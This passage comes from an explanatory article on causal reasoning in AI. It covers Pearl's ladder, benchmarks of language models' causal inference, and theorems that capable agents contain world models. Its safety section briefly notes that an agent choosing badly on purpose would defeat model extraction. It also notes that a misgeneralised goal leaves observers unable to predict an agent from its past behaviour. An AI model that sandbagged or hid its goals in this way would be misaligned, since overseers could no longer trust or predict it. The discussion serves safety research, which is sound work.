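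Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He said that a user who asked it about inoculations, in a problem with the same structure, would have to start prompting from scratch.

Pearl placed reinforcement learning higher, at "level one and three-fourths", because the machine learns from the results of its own interventions. A chess program can learn that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. In his view, it still can't infer anything about a third move it hasn't tried, or predict the result of doing A and B together when it has only tried each alone. However, a program like AlphaZero does evaluate unfamiliar moves by their resemblance to familiar ones, though its estimate may be badly wrong if the new move works in a different way.

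### Text and the hierarchy theorem

In 2023 Pearl said that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore" for systems trained on text. He was more exact on The Peterman Pod in 2026, saying that language models do not violate the restrictions, because they summarise world models that people have already written down instead of looking at raw data. A physician who writes that smoking causes cancer has interpreted the data with the help of experiments and biology, and the language model receives that interpretation.

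This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the training data includes information from the second rung, written as sentences. In the coin example, the records are the same in a world where Y copies the coin X and in one where both copy a hidden coin. But suppose people in each world have also set X by hand and written down what happened. In the first world they report that Y followed X, and in the second that it didn't. A network trained only to predict these reports will learn different things in the two worlds.

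A language model also picks up the mistakes of the people who wrote its training text. Pearl said its knowledge is biased by their opinions, which is fine as long as they were smart. He added that nobody has yet worked out how the models summarise the text.

### The dispute over "causal parrots"

In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues started from Pearl's harsher remark that large models are "castles in the air". They too noticed that the causal assumptions may be part of the observed data, which they called a loophole in the hierarchy theorem. Their example is that altitude lowers temperature, which one can learn from thermometer readings on many mountains or from Wikipedia, where the causal fact is just another pattern in the text.

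Zečević and colleagues defined a "meta" structural causal model as one whose observational data contain the answers to interventional questions about another model. They conjectured that a language model answers a causal question correctly only if the answer was in its training data and repeating it helped to reduce the training error. Such a model would be a "causal parrot". Pearl would agree that the knowledge comes from the training data, but Zečević and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that language models "cannot be causal".

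Testing the conjecture directly would have meant tracing each answer back through the training data, so they tested how well the models answered. On 20 questions of the type "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 scored 45 percent and two other models scored 50 and 20 percent. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-3 answered every question correctly. The others improved partly because they began answering yes to every question, which was correct 75 percent of the time. GPT-4 scored 100 percent without examples, but some of the experiments had been online before OpenAI trained it.

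Another of their experiments is harder to explain as the model repeating text it has seen. They wrote 15 questions about short causal chains, some with invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4 answered 13 correctly, and all 15 when given worked examples. No article states that Quab causes Blaong, so the model must have applied a general rule to new terms. It presumably learned the rule from text, as students of logic do. The result is also evidence against Pearl's claim that a model has to start again whenever the subject changes.

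The best-known optimistic results came from Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan, in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). They used the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, about a hundred pairs of variables where the task is to say which one causes the other. Statistical algorithms work from measurements of the variables, but Kıcıman and colleagues gave the language models only the variables' names. According to *CausalEval* (2024), GPT-3.5 chose the right direction 81 percent of the time with a plain prompt and 89 percent with a better one, which beat the traditional statistical methods.

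Zečević and colleagues replied that this did not show causal inference. The collection's maintainers do not guarantee that all its answers are correct, and some pairs are odd, such as the week of measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk. More importantly, anyone who has read that mountains are cold can answer the altitude question without looking at the measurements.

They were right about what the test measures. Recalling known causes is still useful, because Pearl's methods require someone to supply a causal diagram, and a language model trained on the medical literature can draft one. But recalling a known cause is different from calculating an effect from a given diagram, and both are different from discovering a cause that nobody has described. Much of the disagreement since 2023 comes from treating evidence about one of these abilities as evidence about another.

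### Calculating from a given diagram

Jin and colleagues published the CLadder benchmark in 2023 to test formal inference separately from recall. It has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions from all three rungs. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each item has a causal graph, a question about it, a program that computes the answer, and a template that turns the item into English. Some versions use nonsense words or relationships that contradict common sense. Because the problem statement contains the graph and all the numbers, *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) classes CLadder as a closed test, which measures whether a model can carry out an inference when it has everything it needs.

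Early models did badly, but scores have risen a lot since then. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with the CLadder software and tried them on successive OpenAI models:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5, answering at once | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning first | 94.7% |

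GPT-5.5 did about as well on counterfactual questions as on questions about correlation, scoring 94 percent on each when it reasoned first, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Other companies' reasoning models reached similar levels. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports 92 percent for DeepSeek-R1 on a sample of 100 questions.

Clarke and colleagues do not believe these scores show causal reasoning. They found that many CLadder questions have a shortcut. A typical question about an average effect gives the probability of an outcome with and without the treatment, and asks whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the correct answer. That method would fail in the smoking example, where the rates are 0.2 and 0.5 although smoking has no effect, but CLadder evidently has few cases like that. In questions about collider bias, the correct answer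 depends only on whether the question contains a "not".

A random forest, a simple statistical classifier that does no causal reasoning, reached 87 percent after training on surface features such as the length of the question and which number came first. Clarke and colleagues then trained four small open models on CLadder examples. All four passed 80 percent after 2,000 examples and 94 percent after 16,000. Copies of the benchmark are widely available online, so the companies' models may have learned the same patterns.

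They also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background conditions and the causal graph lowered five leading models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing the probabilities made the answer impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong.

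These experiments discredit CLadder as a test more than they discredit the models. If most questions have the same answer with or without the graph, a competent statistician would also lose few points without it. GPT-5.5 gains 13 points when it reasons before answering, which suggests that it does some calculation, because reasoning first shouldn't improve answers that come from a memorised pattern. But CLadder can't show how much calculation the model does, because even a random forest does very well on the benchmark.

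Clarke and colleagues' last argument is that the models score between 48.6 and 52.2 percent on CounterBench, another set of counterfactual questions. These scores are at chance level, but they probably reflect the set-up more than the models' ability. The prompt called for a one-word answer, and every model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 got practically the same score, despite more than three years of progress.

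A better test needs new problems in which the obvious shortcut fails. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) built one in *CausalDS*. For each problem, they generated a hidden structural causal model, wrote a realistic story around its graph, and produced a table of data from the model. The language model being tested works as an agent that can write and run code over several steps, without internet access. Sometimes the story and the data don't determine the effect, and the right response is to decline to answer.

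One of their stories concerns farmers who receive a subsidy for irrigation. Irrigation increases soil erosion. The permeability of the subsoil is an unmeasured confounder, because it influences both the decision to irrigate and the erosion. The subsidy is an instrument, a variable that influences the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. It looks like a natural experiment, and with further assumptions it can be used to estimate irrigation's effect on erosion for the farmers whom it persuades to irrigate. But it doesn't determine the average effect across all farmers, so an agent asked for that average should abstain.

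Leban and colleagues ran twelve agents on a realistic exam of 100 tasks and a harder one of 200. All of them read the causal graph from the story almost without error, but they differed much more in judging whether the data could answer the question. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1 percent of the tasks with a right-or-wrong answer on the realistic exam and 90.4 percent on the hard one, while the weakest model, Gemma 4 26B, passed 59.2 and 47.4 percent. The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, usually because the story contained an instrumental variable. Some models gave correct answers to nearly every identifiable question but abstained on only about half of the unidentifiable ones.

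The agents were also overconfident, since their 95 percent intervals for average effects contained the true value less than 95 percent of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was sound but the interval was too narrow. Even GPT-6 Astra gave poor intervals when the measurements were very noisy.

Pearl has offered a standard for judging such results. On The Peterman Pod he defended his old saying that faking intelligence is having it. A machine with no causal model would need an astronomically large memory to store correct answers to every causal question about even a moderate number of variables, so a machine that answers them correctly must be doing something better than looking up answers. He thinks language models don't need that much memory because they take the answers from people. But nobody had published answers about the graphs that Leban and colleagues generated,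 so the models could not have taken them from anyone. By Pearl's standard, GPT-6 Astra's results are good evidence that it can reason with a causal diagram, though they don't show that it could have found the diagram itself.

### Discovering causes from data

Jin and colleagues published a second benchmark in 2023, Corr2Cause, which starts from correlations instead of a graph. Suppose that A and B each correlate with C, that A is independent of B, and that there are no other variables. The only graph that fits is the collider A → C ← B, so A causes C. The benchmark has more than 200,000 problems of this sort. Jin and colleagues tested 17 models, none newer than 2023, and found that they did little better than guessing. Training on the problems helped, but the gains mostly disappeared when the researchers changed the variable names or the wording.

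In the same year, Lampinen and colleagues challenged the assumption that a system trained on passive data can't learn to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, they trained networks to imitate recordings of an expert who first experimented with the variables and then used the results. At test time, the networks applied this strategy to gather their own interventional data, and they found and used causal links that had never occurred in training. Lampinen and colleagues also found that language models could pick up such strategies from a few examples with explanations in the prompt.

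This result fits the hierarchy theorem, which limits what one can conclude from passive data about the system that produced them, but doesn't prevent one from learning a method from passive data and then applying it. So if a language model can run experiments, how well it experiments matters more than what information its training data contain about a particular system.

Some researchers doubt that language models should make any decisions in causal discovery. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) takes the position in its title. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) gives that position some support. It compares language models with PC, an older link-deleting algorithm that came out of Spirtes and Glymour's work on causal discovery. Each method could observe a hidden system, run a limited number of interventions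 and then submit a graph.

Deb and colleagues scored the graphs by F1, which combines the share of submitted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that were found. PC, with a simple rule for choosing interventions, scored 42.7 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7, GPT-5.4 scored 22.9 and a random graph scored 23.6. PC drew few arrows, most of them correct, while the language models drew more and made more mistakes. None of these scores is good, and neither language model was among the strongest available by the time of publication. Deb and colleagues present the results as an audit of their benchmark.

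In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents that make correct predictions also understand the mechanism. Their agent works in a simulated laboratory with two crystals whose properties, such as temperature, radiation and resonance frequency, obey the same hidden equations. It can adjust the properties of one crystal and has to predict the resonance frequency of the other, then write down the causal graph and the equation for the frequency.

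With six variables and only passive observations, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92 percent of the time, but its graphs had an F1 of 0.47. When it had fewer observations but could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80 percent and its F1 rose to 0.80. This is what one would expect from the ladder, because an agent can predict the frequency using only the equation that produces it, even if it is wrong about how the other properties influence each other. Interventions help it find the rest of the graph.

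Choosing the interventions seems to matter too. Yang and colleagues gave a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, a ready-made series of informative interventions instead of letting it choose. On graphs with four variables, its predictions improved from 48 to 90 percent, but the graphs it produced got worse.

The agents used only about half of the experiments they were allowed, whether or not they found the right answer. Those that failed often submitted a theory that contradicted data they had already collected. When Yang and colleagues made the agent check its theory against its data before answering, accuracy on the four-variable graphs rose from 48 to 60 percent.

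### Pearl's automated scientist

On The Peterman Pod, Pearl proposed a test that would rule out borrowed knowledge. The system would receive raw data about patients, smoking and cancer, run some experiments, and then be asked what it had learned. He thinks today's language models could not be automated scientists of this kind without access to articles on the internet. He objects more to what they learn from than to how they are built. When the interviewer asked whether a fleet of robots could solve this by running experiments and feeding the results back into a language model, Pearl said "Sure", although he would still want to know how people do it.

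*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far. An agent receives a report that the output of a system, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward, has fallen. It has about 25 controls and 15 experiments with which to find the cause and recommend a remedy. In each experiment it either records 400 units as they are or sets any combination of controls on 400 new ones.

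The controls have realistic names, but Chen and colleagues assigned their causal roles at random. A treatment that textbooks recommend may do nothing or cause harm in these systems. What the agent has read is therefore of little help, and it has to experiment to learn what each control does. The passive data can also mislead it, because the systems contain confounders, selection effects and similar problems.

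A remedy succeeds if it achieves at least 90 percent of the improvement from the best available remedy. To pass the whole test, the agent must also give a largely correct account of the mechanism. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43 percent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models passed in less than 4 percent.

Counting only the remedy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 53 percent of cases. Its success depended heavily on the type of problem:

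| What makes the problem hard | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The cause is hidden and only one control reaches it | 83% | 65% |
| One control improves the reported outcome but not the real one | 78% | 72% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 38% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 3% |
| Two independent causes each need a remedy | 6% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% |

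The figures for GPT-6 Astra are rough because they come from only six problems of each type, with three attempts at each. Even so, the third row is hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems only repeat correlations or received facts. In those problems, following the correlation would mean moving the control the wrong way, and the literature doesn't help, yet GPT-6 Astra found a working remedy more than half the time.

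The last two rows bring to mind Pearl's remark that a machine trained on interventions can't combine them. In the problems with two independent causes, agents rarely recommended a remedy for both. In the subgroup problems, which also have a second cause, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out the exact policy for the subgroups three times but left out the remedy for the other cause each time.

Chen and colleagues recorded how far each investigation got. The two GPT-6 models tried a control that mattered, on its own and in the helpful direction, in about 90 percent of cases. But they tried a working remedy in only about half. In the rest, they were usually missing a second control or the right dose. Across all the models, agents that had tried a working remedy recommended it 95 percent of the time, but only 55 percent of the working remedies came with a correct explanation.

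Part of the difficulty was keeping track of earlier results. At each step the agent saw only its latest result and its own notes, although it could run code on the stored data. When Chen and colleagues showed it the full history, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 41 percent on its first run to 56 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 13 points when it had 30 experiments instead of 15. These scores therefore depend on the test conditions as well as on how well the models understand causation.

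A much simpler program found remedies almost as often, succeeding in 51 percent of cases against 53 percent for GPT-6 Astra, the best language model. The program ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and tested them in that order. The comparison slightly favors the program, since it kept all its data in memory and did not have to make its requests in English. The program was also poor at explaining the mechanism and couldn't solve the problems in the last two rows either. But the result shows that an agent can repair many of these systems with a crude search.

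The agents did better when someone else framed the question, which suggests that deciding what to investigate is harder for them than investigating it. In a companion test, Chen and colleagues told the agents which effect to investigate or which decision to make. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, got 94 percent right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90 percent, although it could repair almost nothing in the main test.

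Whether this refutes Pearl depends on what "without access to the Internet articles" means. If it means that the articles don't contain the answer, some language models can already do a modest version of what he thought they couldn't, on simulated systems with a fixed list of controls. If it means that the system must never have read any articles, nobody has run the test, and a language model with no text to learn from couldn't understand the instructions. Human scientists would also fail that test, since they learn to design experiments from teachers and books.

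Pearl proposes combining the statistical strength of language models with an explicit calculus of interventions and counterfactuals, and he sees no obstacle to reaching human-level intelligence that way. Agents that write and run their own code can already use such a calculus as a tool. They would still have to decide which variables to put in the causal diagram and which experiments to run, and in the 2026 tests they were weakest at these decisions.

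## Proofs that adaptable agents must model their world

Pearl expected machines without a causal model to stay well short of human-level intelligence. Yet neural networks often cope with new situations although nobody has built a causal model into them. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024), two causal researchers at Google DeepMind, proved that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment has learned a causal model of that environment, regardless of how it was trained or what it is made of.

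### The theorem about changing environments

In their setting, an agent observes part of its environment, makes a decision using a rule called its policy, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The environment is a Bayesian network whose arrows run from cause to effect. The theorem requires assumptions about the agent's regret, the changes it faces and its task.

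Regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of the agent's policy. It must stay below some limit δ after every change.

The changes are "local interventions", which alter a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, such as fixing it at a constant, adding a set amount to it or flipping yes to no. Every random mixture of such interventions also counts. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain afterwards, like a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had a certain treatment.

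The task must be one in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that matter for utility. Diagnosis qualifies, since naming a disease doesn't alter it, but steering a robot doesn't qualify. There must also be no single policy that is best in every environment, or an agent could do well without knowing anything about its environment.

For almost all such tasks, the policies of an agent with zero regret determine the causal graph over all the variables that influence utility, along with its probabilities. "Almost all" again means the exceptions have zero volume. If regret is small but not zero, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the reconstructed graph may lack some weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse: an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

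### Finding the arrow from an agent's guesses

The proof works by having the agent decide under a series of different mixtures of interventions and recording where its decision changes. Suppose a barometer hangs in a sealed chamber. In 100 readings, the needle pointed to "low" 40 times, and the pressure was low in 32 of those. It pointed to "high" 60 times, and the pressure was low in 8 of those. The records fit an arrow from pressure to needle and an arrow from needle to pressure equally well. An agent that can't see the needle has to guess whether the pressure is low, and gets a point if it guesses correctly.

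Now somebody holds the needle at "low" by hand. An agent that knows that pressure moves the needle will guess "high", since the pressure is low only 40 percent of the time. An agent that thinks the needle moves the pressure will expect low pressure with 80 percent probability and guess "low".

A single guess reveals only whether the agent's probability is above or below one half. To get the number, we mix two interventions. With probability q we only hold the needle at "low", and otherwise we hold the needle and also pump air out, so that the pressure is certainly low. The agent knows q but not which of the two we did. If p is the probability of low pressure when we only hold the needle, the overall probability of low pressure is qp + (1 − q). A good agent guesses "low" when q is small and switches to "high" when this probability falls to one half:

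qp + (1 − q) = 0.5, so p = 1 − 1/(2q)

If the agent switches at q = 5/6, then p = 0.4. Holding the needle at "high" gives the same switching point and so the same p, which shows that the needle doesn't affect the pressure. Finding the arrow from pressure to needle requires a task whose score also depends on the needle, as in Richens and Everitt's own two-variable example. One then repeats the procedure with the roles of the two variables swapped. With more variables, Richens and Everitt fix all but one and check which of the fixed variables affect it.

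They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and showed that it can recover the causal network from the agent's choices alone.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, since policies that succeed under interventions contain second-rung information. Richens and Everitt add that rewarding an agent for success in many environments gives it a reason to learn the causal model, but it can't learn a model that its training data don't determine. So Pearl was right that adapting to such changes requires causal knowledge.

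### The theorem about many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that agents that can pursue many goals need an internal model of their world. This time the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model.

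The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and each can be reached from every other. An action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to repair a machine step by step or else find an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

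Richens and colleagues proved that one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even for an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the error is at most about 0.03 at depth 1,001.

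The extraction procedure offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot gets through a sticky door on 70 percent of attempts. We give it a choice of two goals: press the red button and then get through on at most k of ten attempts, or press the blue button and then get through on more than k. The first button it presses shows which outcome it considers more likely. The chance of at most six successes is 35 percent and the chance of at most seven is 62 percent, so a perfect agent presses blue up to k = 6 and red from k = 7. To estimate the success rate, the procedure subtracts one half from the switching point and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 0.65 here and would give 0.695 with 100 attempts. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, but the limit on its failures also limits how far off the switch can be.

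Agents that optimize only for the next step are an exception. To reach the next room immediately, a robot has to know which action is most likely to get it there, but it doesn't have to know whether the probability is 0.9 or 0.2. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy places no limits on the transition probabilities.

They tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals up to depth 50, the average error of the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of random wandering to 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. The procedure worked well even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

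However, these agents were model-based. Each had estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices alone when the agent is known to have one. Only the proof supports the more interesting claim that an agent built without an explicit model also has one.

The agents in the two theorems need different amounts of knowledge. Transition probabilities predict what follows an action, but they generally don't show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent could pursue any goal involving the barometer without knowing whether the pressure moves the needle or the reverse, as long as nobody interferes with the mechanism. Richens and colleagues suggest there may be a version of Pearl's ladder for agents, on which adapting to new environments takes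 more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

### Extensions and a strange case

Other researchers have since relaxed some of the assumptions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the first theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. The same paper considers agents that are not told which environment they are in, so whatever they know about it must be in their memory of what has happened so far.

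*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the second theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state of the environment. The extension requires δ below one half, since an agent allowed to fail half the time could answer every bet by tossing a coin. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also found a simpler set of goals that gives more accurate estimates as depth increases. Each of these goals is a choice between two sequences.

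Oddly, the result for hidden states implies that a nearly optimal agent must know the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that, for the goals in the proof, moving at random after the first action is as good as any other strategy, because there is no time limit. Only the first action requires intelligence, and it is a bet on events that the agent will never see. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it would not need to know the underlying world, and a penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. Much of the conclusion therefore comes from assuming that the agent is competent, and the theorem does not show that any training process could produce such an agent.

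### Recoverable models and working models

Real systems probably don't meet the conditions of either theorem. The first requires low regret after every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, and the second requires a limit on the agent's worst failure over a set of goals. Even GPT-6 Astra failed often in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can adapt to fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, but their theorem doesn't establish how much.

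The guarantee is also weak for rare events. With δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the estimated probability of a one-in-a-thousand transition can be off by nearly five in a thousand. The extracted model may therefore leave the transition out entirely, which is a serious gap if the rare event is an accident.

Defining what it means for an agent to have a world model is a harder problem. The term usually refers to an internal representation that lets a system predict how its environment will respond to actions. Richens and colleagues use it for any sufficiently accurate estimate of the transition probabilities, and prove that one can calculate such an estimate from the agent's policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of the term "surprisingly ambiguous", and notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model.

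One could recover the transition probabilities from a table that lists the correct first action for each bet in the extraction procedure, but such a table doesn't predict anything or plan with a model. Richens and colleagues accept this limitation. They write that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning, and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

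Pearl's point about how much memory a table of answers would need is only partly helpful here. A network of ordinary size that met the full condition would have to compress the information somehow, and a world model is an obvious way to do that. But the proof uses only a small set of simple goals for each transition, and a table for those could be small. To find out whether a network uses a world model, researchers have to intervene on its internals.

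### What the theorems offer for safety

Formal definitions of harm, deception and manipulation require a causal model of the environment, and some researchers doubt that anyone can obtain one for realistic settings. Richens and Everitt reply that sufficiently capable agents must have learned such a model, so developers could extract it from the agents. Richens and colleagues add that as an agent gets better at long-term goals, it becomes more dangerous and the model extracted from it becomes more accurate.

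The idea is attractive, but the existing procedure is far from practical. Someone has to list all the states in advance and offer the agent a series of bets for each combination of state, action and outcome. Even the experiment's tiny environment has 2,000 combinations. The agent also has to choose as well as it can, because deliberately bad choices would produce a false model.

A safety tester usually has much less information about an agent than the theorems assume. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out what an observer can predict about an agent in a new environment after watching it in a familiar one. They assume that the agent acts on a structural causal model, maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the familiar environment.

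In their main example, Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses whether to treat patients. With treatment, 60 percent of patients recover, and without it, 40 percent do. Blood pressure also matters, and 40 percent of patients have it at a certain level. The AI then moves to a clinic where another drug holds everybody's blood pressure at that level. They give two causal models that agree perfectly with everything observed so far. Under the first, 80 percent of patients in the new clinic would recover with treatment and 20 percent without it. Under the second, 40 percent would recover with treatment and 80 percent without it. The AI will treat patients if it has learned the first model and withhold treatment if it has learned the second, but nobody can tell from its past behaviour which one it has learned.

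The effect of treatment is uncertain because nobody has seen how the other 60 percent of patients respond at the new blood pressure. The known patients contribute 20 percentage points in favour of treatment, and the unknown ones could add or subtract up to 60. The AI may therefore believe that treatment changes the success rate by anything from −40 to +80 points. Its behaviour rules out beliefs outside this range, but doesn't show whether it would choose to treat at the new blood pressure.

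If the AI learns that something about the patients has changed, but the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't use the AI's past behaviour to rule out any decision. The observer also can't infer whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have had the same outcome if they had belonged to another group. The observer can narrow down the AI's beliefs about harm, but only to a range. In the original clinic, the share of patients whom the AI expects to recover only if untreated could be anywhere from 0 to 40 percent.

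These results apply the causal hierarchy theorem to people observing an AI, and they hold even if the observer has unlimited data. They also assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise. If training has given the agent a goal that merely correlates with the intended one, the range of possible behaviour widens, and if the observer knows nothing about the correlation, past behaviour does not help predict what the agent will do.

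Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range, especially if those environments include some of the changes it will meet in use. Knowing part of the causal diagram also narrows it. Bellot and colleagues take their results as support for designing AI systems around world models that people can examine, or for inferring the models that systems have learned, instead of relying on behaviour alone.

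## The case for explicit models and calibrated uncertainty

Since the days of expert systems, Bayesian network researchers have wanted AI systems with models that people can examine. Their objections to deep learning don't depend on Pearl's ladder of causation. They argued that even for questions of plain association, a neural network answers only the question it was trained on, nobody can inspect its assumptions, and it gives little warning when it is likely to be wrong.

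### Functions and models

Ghahramani (2015), in *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence*, gives a small example of what an explicit model can do. One person in 10,000 has a genetic predisposition that raises the risk of a rare disease from one in a million to one in ten. The disease produces a symptom in 80 percent of patients, and 80 percent of people with the predisposition have a certain genetic marker. One percent of people without the disease have the symptom anyway, and 1 percent of people without the predisposition have the marker. From these numbers, a Bayesian network gives the probability of disease for whatever the doctor happens to know:

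| What the doctor knows | Probability of disease |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0011% |
| The patient has the symptom | 0.088% |
| The patient has the marker | 0.079% |
| The patient has both | 6% |

The same network also implies that about 73 percent of people with the disease have the marker. A neural network that predicts the disease from the symptom and the marker could learn the 6 percent figure, but it would have no output for the probability that someone with the disease has the marker.

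Darwiche's *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017; published in Communications of the ACM in 2018) bases a general critique on the difference between models, which represent knowledge and allow a system to reason with it, and functions, which only turn inputs into outputs. His example is a balloon with a lever resting on top. With enough measurements, one can learn a function that predicts the lever's height from the amount of air in the balloon. But the function doesn't represent the mechanism, so it can't predict what happens if somebody pinches the balloon. Darwiche thought this limitation mattered most after a mistake, such as when a self-driving car kills someone and people need to know why.

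He thought the success of deep learning revealed more about the tasks than about neural networks. Recognising objects, for instance, turned out to require a function simple enough to fit with the data and computers of the 2010s. Researchers had also relaxed their standards. Early work on machine translation aimed for perfect accuracy because a mistranslation could cause a political crisis, whereas someone reading a web page in French is happy with the gist. Animals also have many of the new abilities. Dogs can respond to speech and cats navigate better than self-driving cars, but nobody credits them with human intelligence.

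When someone objected that no animal can play Go, Darwiche replied that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human players, combined neural networks with search and other older techniques, and that nobody knew whether a network alone could play so well. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind came close to answering that question for chess. They trained a single network on a chess engine's evaluations, and it played fast games at grandmaster level without searching ahead.

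Another objection, raised at a deep learning workshop, was that networks learn representations and not just functions, since researchers choose an architecture to suit the task. Darwiche called choosing an architecture "function engineering". In his view, an architecture only narrows the set of functions that training can find, just as choosing a graph narrows the set of distributions a Bayesian network can represent.

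He also criticized his own field. In the late 1980s, when probabilistic methods began to solve problems that logic had failed to solve, their advocates silenced the argument, which he thought had merit, that people don't reason probabilistically. Leading departments then nearly stopped teaching logic, and researchers later lacked the skills to combine it with probability. He feared deep learning would crowd out other work in the same way.

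Darwiche considered it an open question how far function fitting could go, and asked whether deep learning systems could pass a science test for middle schoolers. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on open research conjectures in geometry. Darwiche's claim that a function answers only one kind of question is also outdated. It was fair for an image classifier, but a language model takes the question as part of its input, so a single function can answer questions about disease given symptoms, symptoms given disease, or a pinched balloon.

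The point about explanation has held up better. A language model will give reasons for recommending surgery if a patient asks, but the same function produces those reasons, and they may not describe the computation that led to the recommendation. In Ghahramani's network, a doctor can check each number.

### Uncertainty about the model itself

Ghahramani's main argument concerns uncertainty. Any set of data is consistent with many models, so he thinks a learning system should keep track of how plausible each one is. Bayes' rule gives the calculation. If θ stands for a model's parameters and D for the data,

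P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) P(θ) / P(D)

The prior, P(θ), is the probability distribution over parameter values before observing the data D, and the posterior, P(θ | D), is the distribution after observing them. To make a prediction, the system averages the predictions from all parameter values, weighting each by its posterior probability.

Suppose a drug has cured both patients who took it. The cure rate that best fits the data is 100 percent. If every cure rate was equally plausible beforehand, averaging over the posterior gives the next patient a 75 percent chance of being cured. If the drug had cured 200 patients out of 200, the average would be 99.5 percent, but the best fit would still be 100 percent, so someone who kept only the best fit couldn't tell the two situations apart.

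Ghahramani also argues for using probability rather than some other measure of confidence, because a system whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. For example, a system that is 60 percent sure of rain and 60 percent sure of no rain would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, spending $1.20 to get back $1.

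Ghahramani accepted that, for models with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior hardly matters with enough data. In the drug example, the two methods nearly agree after 200 patients. He said that his concern was not with tasks like image recognition, for which data are plentiful, but he pointed out that many large data sets are really collections of small ones. A hospital, for example, may have millions of records but very little information about any one patient.

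Deep networks give probabilities, but usually from a single set of weights. In the doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) notes that a network trained to tell cats from dogs will return an answer even for a picture of a pizza. It may give "cat" a probability of 99 percent. That figure does not account for the possibility that other weights that fit the training pictures equally well would have answered "dog". How much harm this omission does in practice depends on how accurate the networks' probabilities are, which researchers can measure.

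### Measuring calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

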